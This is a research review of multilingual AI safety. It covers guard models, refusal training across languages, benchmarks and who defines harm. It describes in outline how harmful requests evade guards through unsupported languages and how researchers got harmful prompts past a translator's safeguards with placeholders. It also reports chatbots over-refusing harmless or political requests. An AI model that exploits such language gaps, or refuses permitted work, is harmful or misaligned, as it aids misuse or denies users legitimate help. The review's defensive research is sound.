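Verma and colleagues, like earlier researchers, attribute many safety failures to safety training that covers fewer languages than the model's general abilities do. A separate guard can have the same gap. If a chatbot can give useful answers in 100 languages but its guard can judge only 40, anyone who wants harmful help can ask in one of the other 60. By this argument, a guard must understand every language the main model can use.

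OmniGuard meets this requirement by design, because its classifier relies on the main model's understanding. Its accuracy in each language roughly followed Llama's accuracy at telling positive from negative statements in that language. In languages that Llama handled poorly, the guard was weaker, but Llama was also less able to give harmful help. The protection is still incomplete, with average accuracy of 86.2% in the 53 natural languages and 73.1% in the 20 ciphers.

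Another reading of the argument is that a guard must be about as capable as the main model. Wang and Li take a similar position, reporting that guards with up to 4 billion parameters struggle with ambiguity and disguised attacks, especially across languages, and that guards above 10 billion do better. They tested only one size of their own guard, but the RTP-LX results for Qwen3Guard also suggest that larger guards do better.

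The African-language encoder suggests that a guard can be far less capable than the model it protects. Deciding whether a request is harmful is easier than answering it, and OmniGuard was sometimes fairly accurate in languages where Llama's judgement of positive and negative statements was close to chance. SEALGuard's method also lost less than one point of F1 when the model shrank from 7 billion parameters to 1.5 billion. But the encoder and the small SEALGuard model were both trained on data in the languages they were tested on. Size made a large difference for Qwen3Guard on RTP-LX, where the smallest model had little or no training data in many of the languages. Training data in a language can apparently make up for some of a guard's smaller size, but the encoder's results give no reason to expect protection in languages beyond the ten it was trained on.

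That limitation is the main reason to use a strong general model as the guard. Such a model already works in many languages and needs no new safety data for each one. On AfriGuard, general models beat most purpose-built guards. But competence in a language is not enough by itself. SeaLLM was built for Southeast Asian languages and still missed 85% of harmful prompts until Shan and colleagues fine-tuned it.

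A strong general model is also slower and more expensive to run on every message, and using a closed one means sending users' messages to another company. The model's safeguards can also prevent it from giving a verdict. Azime and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 gave none on some harmless prompts, and a system that refuses whenever a verdict is missing would wrongly refuse those requests.

A developer could combine the two approaches by using a small guard for clear cases and sending uncertain ones to a general model. Suppose the general model uses 100 times as much compute per check as the small guard, and 5% of a million messages are uncertain. If one check by the small guard takes one unit of compute, the total is 1,000,000 + 50,000 × 100 = 6 million units, compared with 100 million for sending everything to the general model. This is safe only if the small guard reports low confidence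 when it is likely to be wrong. It may report high confidence in wrong answers for a language missing from its training data, so the system should send all messages in such languages to the general model, whatever the small guard's score.

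## Training the model itself to refuse in many languages

Developers can train the chatbot itself to refuse harmful requests in more languages, which avoids running a separate guard model to check each message. They can do this by training on refusals in many languages, by carrying over what the model learned in English, or by editing selected weights (the parameters that training adjusts).

### Learning from refusals and from pairs of replies

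In supervised fine-tuning, each example contains a request x and the reply y that the model should give. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

L = −log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that reply. For a harmful request in Swahili, y is a refusal in Swahili. The model learns to make the refusal more likely, but the example does not include the harmful answer it should avoid.

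DPO, introduced earlier as a form of preference training, adds that answer. One example might contain a Swahili request for a forged doctor's note, a refusal in Swahili (the chosen reply, y_w) and the text of a forged note in Swahili (the rejected reply, y_l). The loss is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))]),

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before training, β is a chosen constant and σ turns any number into a probability.

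Suppose the frozen copy gives the refusal a log-probability of −40 and the forged note −30, so the note is more likely. Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Training then moves the refusal to −32 and the note to −52. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × [8 − (−22)]) = −log σ(3) ≈ 0.05, and the refusal is now much more likely than the note.

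### English-only and multilingual training compared

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* used DPO to test whether training in English is enough. The researchers built RefusEU, a set of preference pairs in 12 European languages. Language models wrote the harmful requests, the refusals and the harmful answers, and two guard models filtered them. The researchers checked 1,200 of the refusals by hand and found that all were valid.

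The training started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal direction other developers had removed, so that any later refusal would come from the new training. The table gives the percentage of harmful test requests that received a harmful reply. The less-resourced languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, high-resource | 8B, less-resourced | 70B, high-resource | 70B, less-resourced |
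|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The paper concludes that English-only training is not enough, and the larger model's results support this. In Slovenian, for example, that model gave harmful replies to 19.8% of requests after English-only training and 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. But the smaller model did better in the less-resourced languages after English-only training than after training in all 12, with one-twelfth as much data.

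This may be partly because the smaller model often switched to English. English-only training cut the share of replies in the user's language by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The larger model almost always replied in the user's language.

The researchers also trained the smaller model on one language at a time. After training on English alone, it gave harmful replies to 6.2% of Latvian requests, compared with 8.1% after training on Latvian alone. The model trained on Latvian gave harmful replies to 35% of English requests. Refusal therefore transferred much better from English to Latvian than the other way round.

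This training did little damage to the models' general knowledge. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many languages, the smaller model averaged 52.4% before DPO and between 52.0% and 52.4% after it. The larger model fell from 73.0% to between 72.7% and 72.9%. However, every preference pair taught the model to refuse, and the study did not focus on whether it then refused more harmless requests.

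These results provide little evidence about languages such as Yoruba or Khmer. All 12 languages use the Latin alphabet, and the larger model could already write in all of them. Polish makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, so it is high-resource by that measure. After most of the single-language training runs, harmful replies remained most common in Lithuanian and Latvian, so transfer to languages with much less text could be even weaker.

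### Adding harmless requests to the training

Neuwinger and colleagues trained on a wider range of languages and included harmless requests. To get harmful prompts past a translator's safeguards, they replaced the harmful words with placeholders, translated the template, and then filled the gaps in the target language. Filling the same gaps with harmless words produced matching harmless prompts. They fine-tuned models on data in 44 languages, then trained them with DPO on pairs of their own replies.

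The table shows results before and after both stages. The safety tests cover 60 languages, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 80.2 → 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |
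| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |

Both Apertus models became safer and refused fewer harmless requests. Olmo's rate of unsafe replies fell by 18.6 percentage points, but its rate of refusing harmless requests rose by 17.1 points, so it became little better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Some of those refusals may have been justified, because human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

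DPO mattered most for harmless requests. After fine-tuning alone, Llama refused 14.1% of them, and DPO reduced this to 5.3%. Every model got much worse at mathematics. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that the general instruction data they mixed in may have caused part of this decline.

Results improved almost as much for languages absent from the training data as for those in it. This is better evidence of cross-lingual transfer than RefusEU's because the set of languages is much wider.

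When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, developers must also choose whether to translate the reasoning in the training examples or leave it in English. Al Sahili, in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, compared these options on a small model in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. The average share of safe replies on one benchmark was 37% without training, 66% with English-only training, 81% with translated prompts and English reasoning, and 83% with both translated. Most of the gain over English-only training therefore came from translating the prompts.

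### Matching the strength of English refusals

Translated training data is often poor in the languages that need it most. If a translator garbles a refusal, DPO still trains the model to prefer the garbled text. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that relies less on the translated pairs and more on what the model already does in English.

They measure how strongly a model prefers a safe reply to an unsafe one with the reward gap,

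RG = (1/|y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (1/|y_l|) log π(y_l | x),

where |y| is the length of a reply in tokens. Dividing by length matters because harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals, and a longer text has a lower total probability. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic and 0.05 in Swahili.

Their method, multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO), trains the model to bring the gap in each target language, RG_t, close to the original model's gap in English, RG_en:

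L₁ = (β × RG_t − RG_en)².

With β = 1 and the averages above, the Swahili loss is (0.05 − 1.58)² ≈ 2.34. If training raises the Swahili gap to 1.20, the loss falls to 0.14. Widening the gap beyond 1.58 would raise the loss again, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the preference grows. A second term penalises changes to the model's activations for English prompts. Without this term, safety improved slightly more, but the quality of ordinary replies fell.

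MPO needs pairs of safe and unsafe replies in each target language, although Lemofouet and colleagues describe it as avoiding this, but it doesn't need many. Zhao and colleagues machine-translated 100 English pairs into six languages, for a total of 700 pairs. The table gives the failure rates of Llama-3.1-8B on MultiJail after different kinds of training on these pairs, counting garbled replies as failures.

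| Training | English | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Average of six languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 16.8% | 49.5% | 37.8% | 31.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.7% | 8.6% | 31.8% | 39.4% | 22.3% |
| DPO | 6.4% | 2.5% | 22.9% | 37.1% | 14.7% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 1.9% | 12.4% | 10.8% | 6.0% |

Ordinary DPO barely changed the failure rate in Swahili, while MPO cut it by more than two-thirds. The gain was smaller in Gemma-2-9B, where the average failure rate fell from 11.0% to 6.8%. General knowledge and reasoning scores changed little or improved.

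The method needs one language in which the model already refuses well. When Zhao and colleagues used the Swahili gap as the target instead of the English gap, Llama's average failure rate rose to 44.5%, higher than without training.

### Aligning the model's view of translated prompts

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for replies in the target language. The method needs ordinary safety training data in one language and translations of its prompts. Training pushes the model to represent all translations of a prompt in the same way, so that a refusal learned for one also applies to the others.

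For each prompt, they take the activations at the last token in each language, pass them through a small trainable layer and scale the results to length 1. These vectors become the columns of a matrix. The matrix has as many singular values, s₁, s₂ and so on, as there are languages. The singular values measure how much the columns extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If all the columns point the same way, only the largest value, s₁, is above zero. The consistency loss is

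L_cons = −log[exp(s₁/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)],

where τ is a constant. The total loss adds this, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the loss from DPO or another training method.

With two languages, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c), where c is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. If τ = 1, the loss is 0.69 when the vectors are perpendicular (c = 0), 0.43 when c = 0.6 and 0.22 when they point the same way (c = 1).

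The table shows the share of safe replies from Qwen2.5-7B on harmful prompts held out from the training dataset.

| Training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Pashto | Kurdish | Average of ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 53.3% | 6.1% | 21.1% | 12.2% | 59.6% |
| DPO | 99.4% | 70.6% | 7.2% | 30.0% | 17.2% | 66.4% |
| MPO | 81.1% | 77.2% | 4.4% | 59.4% | 42.8% | 65.5% |
| DPO with consistency loss | 99.4% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 97.2% | 95.9% |

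In Gemma-2-9B, adding the consistency loss to DPO raised the average from 81.5% to 96.8%. These are the largest gains in low-resource languages from any training method covered here. But Bu and colleagues checked general ability with multiple-choice questions and did not measure how often the model refused harmless requests, so some of the gain could come from over-refusal.

MPO did much worse in this comparison than in its developers' tests. It made Gemma slightly less safe on average, whereas Zhao and colleagues found an improvement. The two teams used different test prompts and languages, and researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own. An independent comparison would be more reliable than either team's tests.

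*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) also needs no replies in the target language. Only four of its ten test languages were in the training data, and it reports better safety than earlier methods for languages at every resource level.

### Editing selected weights

Some methods change a small part of a trained model instead of training all of it on multilingual data. Unlike steering at run time, these edits are permanent and add no computation when the model replies.

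Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *Soteria*, edit attention heads, the components that move information between the words of a text. The method has three steps:

1. Find the heads that matter most in a language. The researchers give the model simple tasks in that language, such as naming capital cities, with the example answers shuffled so that it tends to fail. They then restore one head's normal output at a time and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes.
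2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on harmful questions and answers. Subtracting the original weights from the copy's weights gives a "harm vector".
3. Subtract a multiple of the harm vector from the original model, but only in the output weights of the selected heads.

If one of these weights is 0.50 in the original and 0.56 in the harmful copy, its entry in the harm vector is 0.06, and subtracting the vector once gives 0.44. Soteria changes about 3% of the model's weights. Banerjee and colleagues tested it on four open models in 12 languages and report substantially fewer unsafe replies at every resource level. Their low-resource group is Tamil, Telugu and Bengali, which each have tens of millions of speakers and more web text than most African languages.

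As Lemofouet and colleagues describe it, sparse weight editing finds the few weights that carry most of the model's safety behaviour in a high-resource language. It then uses a single formula to calculate a change that moves harmful requests in other languages towards the representations that lead to refusal. The method needs no harmful copy. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) tested it on Llama-3.2-1B with 313 harmful prompts per language and counted the replies that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe.

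| Language | Unmodified | Weight editing | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese | 61 | 27 | 22 |
| Vietnamese | 31 | 4 | 9 |
| Japanese | 149 | 81 | 78 |
| Thai | 69 | 30 | 23 |
| Indonesian | 104 | 38 | 70 |
| Bengali | 179 | 144 | 152 |
| Hebrew | 109 | 115 | 135 |
| Total | 708 | 439 | 489 |

The edit removed 38% of all unsafe replies, compared with 31% for MPO. But Bengali, where the model was least safe, improved by only a fifth, and nearly half of the Bengali prompts still received an unsafe reply. Hebrew became slightly worse under both methods.

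Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, observe that models fine-tuned on instructions in a low-resource language tend to be less safe than similar models for high-resource languages. They address this with layer transplantation, copying or blending selected layers from a model fine-tuned for safety in English into one fine-tuned for the target language. The choice depends on how specialised each part of the model is. The combined model gave fewer harmful replies on MultiJail and did about as well as the target-language model on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. The swap needs no training beyond that of the two original models.

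### Fine-tuning on African-language data

Azime and colleagues used AfriGuard to fine-tune two small open models, Cohere's Tiny Aya Earth and AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, a Qwen model adapted to African languages. They added synthetic data to the human-checked training set, which has about 950 to 980 prompts per language. They compared plain fine-tuning, where the model learns only to give the right reply, with structured fine-tuning, where it first states whether the prompt is safe and which type of harm it involves.

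They then tested whether the models could label prompts safe or unsafe. Plain fine-tuning raised Tiny Aya Earth's weighted F1 in the African languages from 75.5 to 86.8, and structured fine-tuning raised it to 86.4. Training on refusals therefore improved the model's ability to recognise harm about as much as explicit labels did. Only plain fine-tuning also improved its ability to name the type of harm.

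The results differed for AfriqueQwen. Plain fine-tuning helped mainly with English translations of the prompts, where F1 rose from 41.8 to 82.0, and it made the model worse at naming the type of harm. Structured fine-tuning improved that skill but gave a smaller gain in telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. The right training format may therefore depend on the model.

Because these scores measure only classification, Azime and colleagues also had a judge model assess the replies. Training in either format shifted Tiny Aya Earth from failing to help by accident towards refusing properly or redirecting the user suitably. Plain fine-tuning did the same for AfriqueQwen, but the structured format made its behaviour worse, even in English. The gains could be smaller on requests from real users, as could those of the guard model trained on AfriGuard.

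A safe-or-unsafe score could miss this kind of improvement. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* tested a related model, Tiny Aya Global, on harmful prompts that mixed English with another language. On a safe-or-unsafe score, 96% of its replies were safe, but only 66% were refusals. Training that turned the confused replies into clear refusals would barely change the 96%.

### Training that weakens refusal

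Additional training meant to improve safety can also make a model less safe. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the replies of a stronger "teacher". *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used this method, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher, to train open models to resist jailbreaks in several languages. Lemofouet and colleagues report that jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 percentage points.

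The study gives three connected causes. Some training examples were borderline cases in which the teacher refused ambiguously. The students also picked up and exaggerated the teacher's weaknesses, and they forgot some of their earlier safety training. Removing the borderline examples reduced the damage, and two models ended up safer than before distillation, but their reasoning still got worse. Developers who distil refusals therefore need to filter the teacher's replies and compare the student with its original version.

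Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues describe another study by Upadhayay and Behzadan, the developers of X-Guard, in which this happened to safety-trained models fine-tuned on a new or invented language. The result fits Shin and Hwang's observation about models adapted to low-resource languages. A team that adapts a chatbot to Hausa using only recipes and news articles could weaken its safeguards without noticing.

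Cohere Labs found that as few as 50 harmful examples weakened safety, but the damage depended heavily on a training setting that controls the strength of the update. Testing only one value of that setting can therefore make a model look much more or less robust than it is.

### Whether the remedy belongs in pre-training

*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training after pre-training is "structurally ineffective" in low-resource languages because the model has not learned enough of the language for such training to build on. Drawing on a review of 207 studies, the paper reports that reward models, which preference training uses to choose the better of two replies, are right only 49% to 50% of the time in these languages, no better than guessing. It proposes teaching safety during pre-training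 instead, and cites reductions in harm of 78% to 89% from doing so.

The figure is a serious problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, because training cannot reliably teach a language model to refuse if the reward model scores the harmful reply above the refusal half the time. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, MPO and the consistency loss do not need a separate reward model. For DPO, developers can translate English preference pairs and keep their labels.

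The results also contradict the stronger claim, because they show that training after pre-training can work well in at least some low-resource languages. Bu and colleagues raised Qwen's share of safe replies in Swahili from 6% to 93% without repeating pre-training, and Zhao and colleagues cut Llama's failure rate in Swahili from 38% to 11%. Neuwinger and colleagues improved safety even in languages that their training data left out.

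Other results support a weaker version of the argument. Ordinary DPO barely helped in Swahili in two studies, and weight editing helped least in Bengali and Hebrew. The successful methods take a distinction the model already makes in English and apply it to other languages, so the model probably has to understand at least part of the request for them to work. Languages with almost no text online are the hardest test of this, and most of these studies did not include any.

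Lucas and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 followed instructions about 80% of the time in low-resource languages, compared with nearly always in English. Refusal training cannot close this gap, because a model can learn from a few hundred examples to decline a harmful request in Igbo but needs far more Igbo text to answer a harmless one well. Pre-training is the natural stage to provide that text, while later safety training can start with the languages the model already partly understands.

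## What counts as covering a language

A developer who lists Swahili as a supported language could be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Example | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The base model saw text in the language | Most of Qwen3Guard's 119 languages | Whether the model recognises harm in it |
| Safety training included the language | PolyGuard's 17 languages | Whether the training worked |
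| The system passed translated tests | MultiJail in Swahili | How the system handles what local people write |
| The system passed tests that native speakers wrote about local harms | IndoSafety in Javanese | How it handles dialects and harms that the test omits |

Developers advertise language support far more often than they report safety work in those languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at 24 leading models with published technical reports. Twenty supported many languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and adversarial testing. Some companies may do more of this work than they publish.

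Safety training in a language does not guarantee that a guard model can recognise harm in that language. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five systems on statements that native speakers had written or checked in 11 languages. Some statements expressed hatred without slurs or insults. Others looked similar but were harmless, such as a reply condemning a hateful remark. PolyGuard, whose training data included Arabic and Hindi, had an AUC of 0.87 in English but was close to chance in Arabic (0.59) and romanised Hindi (0.54). Individual native speakers separated the same statements with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements) of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi. PolyGuard's developers built it to judge requests to a chatbot, so detecting hate speech differs somewhat from its intended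 task, but that applies equally in English.

### Translated and localised prompts

An English safety prompt might ask a model to "write a text message from the IRS asking for a fee to release a tax refund." A Swahili translation would still mention the IRS, the American tax agency, so the resulting message would fool few people in Kenya. The simplest localised prompt replaces the IRS with the Kenya Revenue Authority. A more thorough one uses a fraud suited to Kenya, such as a message claiming that the sender paid money into the reader's mobile-money account by mistake and needs it back. That version mentions no agency, fee or refund, so a model that learned to refuse the English request might not recognise the Kenyan one.

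Many "culturally adapted" datasets only replace names. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, criticise CultureGuard because it replaces American Social Security numbers with Aadhaar, India's national identity number, but keeps the original Western categories of harm.

Replacing names does not usually make a prompt more likely to succeed. On one of the test sets that Neuwinger and colleagues built, seven of eight models gave unsafe answers less often to localised prompts than to translated ones. The rate for Llama-3.3-70B, for example, fell from 5.3% to 2.6%. The exception was Apertus-8B, whose rate rose from 10.1% to 12.2%. The localised set is smaller and more selective, so the two rates do not cover exactly the same requests. Some localised prompts succeeded where the translated ones had failed, so a test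 should include both kinds. Oppong and colleagues also found that literal and localised prompts produced similar activations within each language.

Larger changes to a test can affect its results more. Mustafa and Wu describe FLAMES, a Chinese test built around local values such as harmony and benevolence. ChatGPT gave bad replies to 53% of its prompts, while attack success rates on two simpler Chinese tests were 1.6% and 3.1%. FLAMES also uses more adversarial prompts, so culture explains only part of the difference.

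### Guards tested on African rules and conversations

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested whether guards could apply rules written for African settings. They started with English questions from a project in which 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries wrote prompts about sensitive local issues. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for a chatbot. Two other models then wrote one conversation in which the chatbot followed the rules and one in which it broke them. Google Translate put the rules and conversations into ten African languages.

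The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for telling the two kinds of conversation apart.

| Model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
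| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The English-centred guards, NeMoGuard and Llama Guard, did poorly in English and worse in the African languages. They were trained on fixed categories of harm, so some of their errors in English probably come from rules that do not match those categories. The two versions of gpt-oss-safeguard, which accept a developer's own rules, did far better in English. But the larger one lost almost 30 points when the rules were also in an African language, so developers may get better results by keeping the rules in English.

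PolyGuard is the exception, scoring slightly higher in the African languages. Even so, neither PolyGuard nor CultureGuard clearly beats a guard that flags everything in those languages. Each question produced one conversation of each kind, so such a guard would score about 67 if the final test kept that balance.

In the last column, which Abdullahi and colleagues call "full localization", only the topics are local. Models wrote the text in English, and it was then machine-translated. Four native speakers checked 20 examples each in four of the languages, and the rest were filtered by an automatic quality score. The filter removed 290 of the 388 Igbo examples. Azime and colleagues relied much more on native speakers, in all ten of their languages.

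### Local data in Singapore

Singaporeans often mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil in one conversation, and many speak Singlish. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a guard for this setting, and the Singapore government now uses it. An OpenAI model turns each text into an embedding, which a small classifier with 0.85 million parameters uses to classify the text. The training set has only 26,207 texts, mostly comments from Singaporean forums.

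Local training data accounted for most of the performance. With the same design, training only on Singaporean comments gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English safety data and 81.5 for both together. On RabakBench, a Singaporean test set from some of the same researchers, LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 in Singlish, while the best of seven other systems scored 69.6. In Tamil, LionGuard 2 scored 66.6, below Google's Model Armor (73.4) and Llama Guard 4 (73.0).

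Tan and colleagues tried to improve the Tamil results by having GPT-4o mini translate the Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil, but the translations made the classifier worse.

| Training data | F1 on Tamil in RabakBench |
|---|---|
| Final mix: 85% Singlish, 15% English | 66.5 |
| Singlish only | 50.9 |
| Singlish with translated Malay and Tamil | 23.1 |
| Translated Tamil only | 21.2 |

Two other Tamil tests showed the same order. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translator misunderstood some comments and softened others. If a softened insult keeps its "unsafe" label, the classifier learns from a mislabeled example. Ge and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, had also found that machine translation into Tamil often removed the insult.

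Translated training data can still help, despite this result. Bu and colleagues used translated prompts to improve refusal in Swahili and Pashto, and a plainly worded harmful request is easier to translate than a slang-filled insult. Developers of guards such as *CREST* (2025) still translate English data on a large scale, using GPT-4.1 for many low-resource languages. It is safer to have native speakers check a sample of the translated data before training, to see whether the harmful meaning was lost.

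### One language in different places

Even native speakers can disagree about a prompt if they live in different places. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) gives the example of the Mandarin word *xífù*, which commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" elsewhere. It also suggests that a guard may need to treat prompts about same-sex marriage differently in Taiwan, where it is legal, than in Singapore.

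Llama Guard 3 was fine-tuned on about 16,000 prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot and a popular Taiwanese forum. The test set had 665 prompts, 133 of them unsafe.

| Guard | Unsafe prompts missed | Safe prompts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58 of 133 | 14 of 532 | 0.676 |
| TWGuard | 8 of 133 | 1 of 532 | 0.965 |

Llama Guard often missed local slang, Taiwanese Hokkien words written in Chinese characters, and hostile remarks phrased as casual questions. Qwen3Guard, which was trained on far more Mandarin, wrongly flagged 21 safe prompts in strict mode, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

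TWGuard's scores probably overstate how well it would work in everyday use. Its training and test prompts came from the same pool, and most of the safe ones were prompts that existing tools had rated low in toxicity. Even a version trained on 1,078 prompts reached an F1 of 0.956, which may reflect an easy test as well as an efficient method. The comparison with Qwen3Guard is still good evidence that training on a large amount of Mandarin data is not enough for a model to judge what is acceptable in Taiwan. A language rule cannot separate Taiwan's standards from Singapore's either, if its detector labels text from both places as Mandarin.

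### Which languages researchers test

Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from the main language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2024. About 28% did not concern model safety. Of the rest, 169 studied only English and 49 studied other languages. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the next most studied language. Swahili and Telugu appeared mainly in papers that covered many languages at once and so had little room to examine either closely. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

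Yong and colleagues describe a widening gap between the number of English-only papers and the number that include another language. In absolute numbers the gap did widen, from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. But the share of papers that included another language was 14% in 2020, 27% in 2021 and 23% in 2024, with no clear trend. The search also required "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, so it would have missed some studies of hate speech in other languages.

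Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 test sets, 27 of them for safety and ten for general ability. Nine of the ten ability tests focus on low-resource languages, but only seven of the 27 safety tests do. Among the safety tests:

- Seven derived their categories of harm locally, and 12 applied Western categories without adapting them.
- Eighteen made no allowance for dialects or mixed-language text.
- Only five systematically measured wrongful flagging or refusal of harmless text.

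The counts are approximate because two reviewers who separately scored a sample of the test sets gave exactly the same score only 51% of the time. They agreed much better on local categories of harm.

*AlbanianLLMSafety* (Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj, 2026) presents the first dedicated safety dataset for Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers. The dataset has 2,951 prompts written in Albanian, but no model results yet. All the prompts are in the formal standard language, so it may miss slang and both main dialects. Native authorship also has limits in AraSafe, an Arabic test covering eight countries. Mustafa and Wu note that about two-thirds of its contributors came from Egypt.

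A test also needs enough prompts. Sabadin and colleagues simulated a system with a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages. With 100 prompts per language, chance alone produced an average gap of 9.2 percentage points between the best and worst languages. They calculate that detecting a language with an error rate 10 points above the others takes about 200 prompts per language, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. A test that covers both harmful and harmless prompts needs that many of each. Gaikwad's 75 prompts per language were too few to detect either difference.

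### Who defines harm

Local definitions of harm can catch abuse that imported ones miss. Mustafa and Wu point out that IndoSafety has seven categories specific to Indonesia, including regional separatism and misrepresentation of Pancasila, the state's founding philosophy. Neither of two widely used Western lists of harms includes them. Missing local abuse can have severe consequences. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 Amnesty International report that found Meta's moderation systems had failed to respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia. Chu and colleagues argue that communities should set their own safety standards instead of accepting those of dominant languages, and Abdullahi and colleagues want regions to have some authority to decide what behaviour is acceptable.

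But a government may define harm in ways that protect itself. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a filter for text and other media, lists "subversive political advocacy" as a harm, covering plans to fundamentally change a political system. It also lists illegal protests and malicious caricatures of political leaders. In a country that bans opposition rallies, a filter with these categories could block a leaflet for a peaceful march. Indonesia's separatism category carries a similar risk because it could cover peaceful arguments for independence as well as incitement to violence.

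Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found political limits of this kind in existing chatbots. They tested ten models with requests that differed only in the country. Chinese-developed models refused political requests about China substantially more often than the same requests about a foreign or fictional place. These models were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. General caution would not explain either pattern, but the experiment cannot show whether regulation, training data or a company's own choices caused them.

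The difference between countries also appeared in models with downloadable weights. A restriction trained into the weights remains when people copy the model, including to countries with different laws. The restriction may not be apparent from the written policy. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* limits its political category to deliberate and demonstrably false information that could cause harm, yet the guard flagged ordinary political questions from Taiwan.

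Using one international list does not avoid the problem, because its definitions can also silence people. Sabadin and colleagues cite research in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. In their own tests, PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic statements, more than in any other language, and missed 16% of the hateful ones. Both error rates were higher than for English.

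Sabadin and colleagues propose defining harm by what a message does instead of the words it uses. Demanding money by deception, threatening someone and persuading a child to keep a secret from their parents are recognisable acts in any language, so they could form a shared core of harms. The researchers have not tested whether a system built this way would treat languages more equally. Two of them founded a company that develops such systems, and the third advises it. A guard must still work in each language, and it may have to process a whole private conversation to distinguish grooming from a brother asking a child to keep a surprise party secret.

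A shared core still needs local additions, which can take two forms. The first describes how a core harm appears locally, such as the Kenyan mobile-money fraud or a slur used in one region. This extends existing protection to more people and should be fairly uncontroversial. The second adds a new kind of harm, such as insulting a leader, and needs much stronger justification. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) has 25 harm subcategories for each country, drawn from local institutions, platforms and laws. Local law is useful for identifying fraud, but it is a poor guide to whether political speech is harmful in countries where the law restricts criticism.

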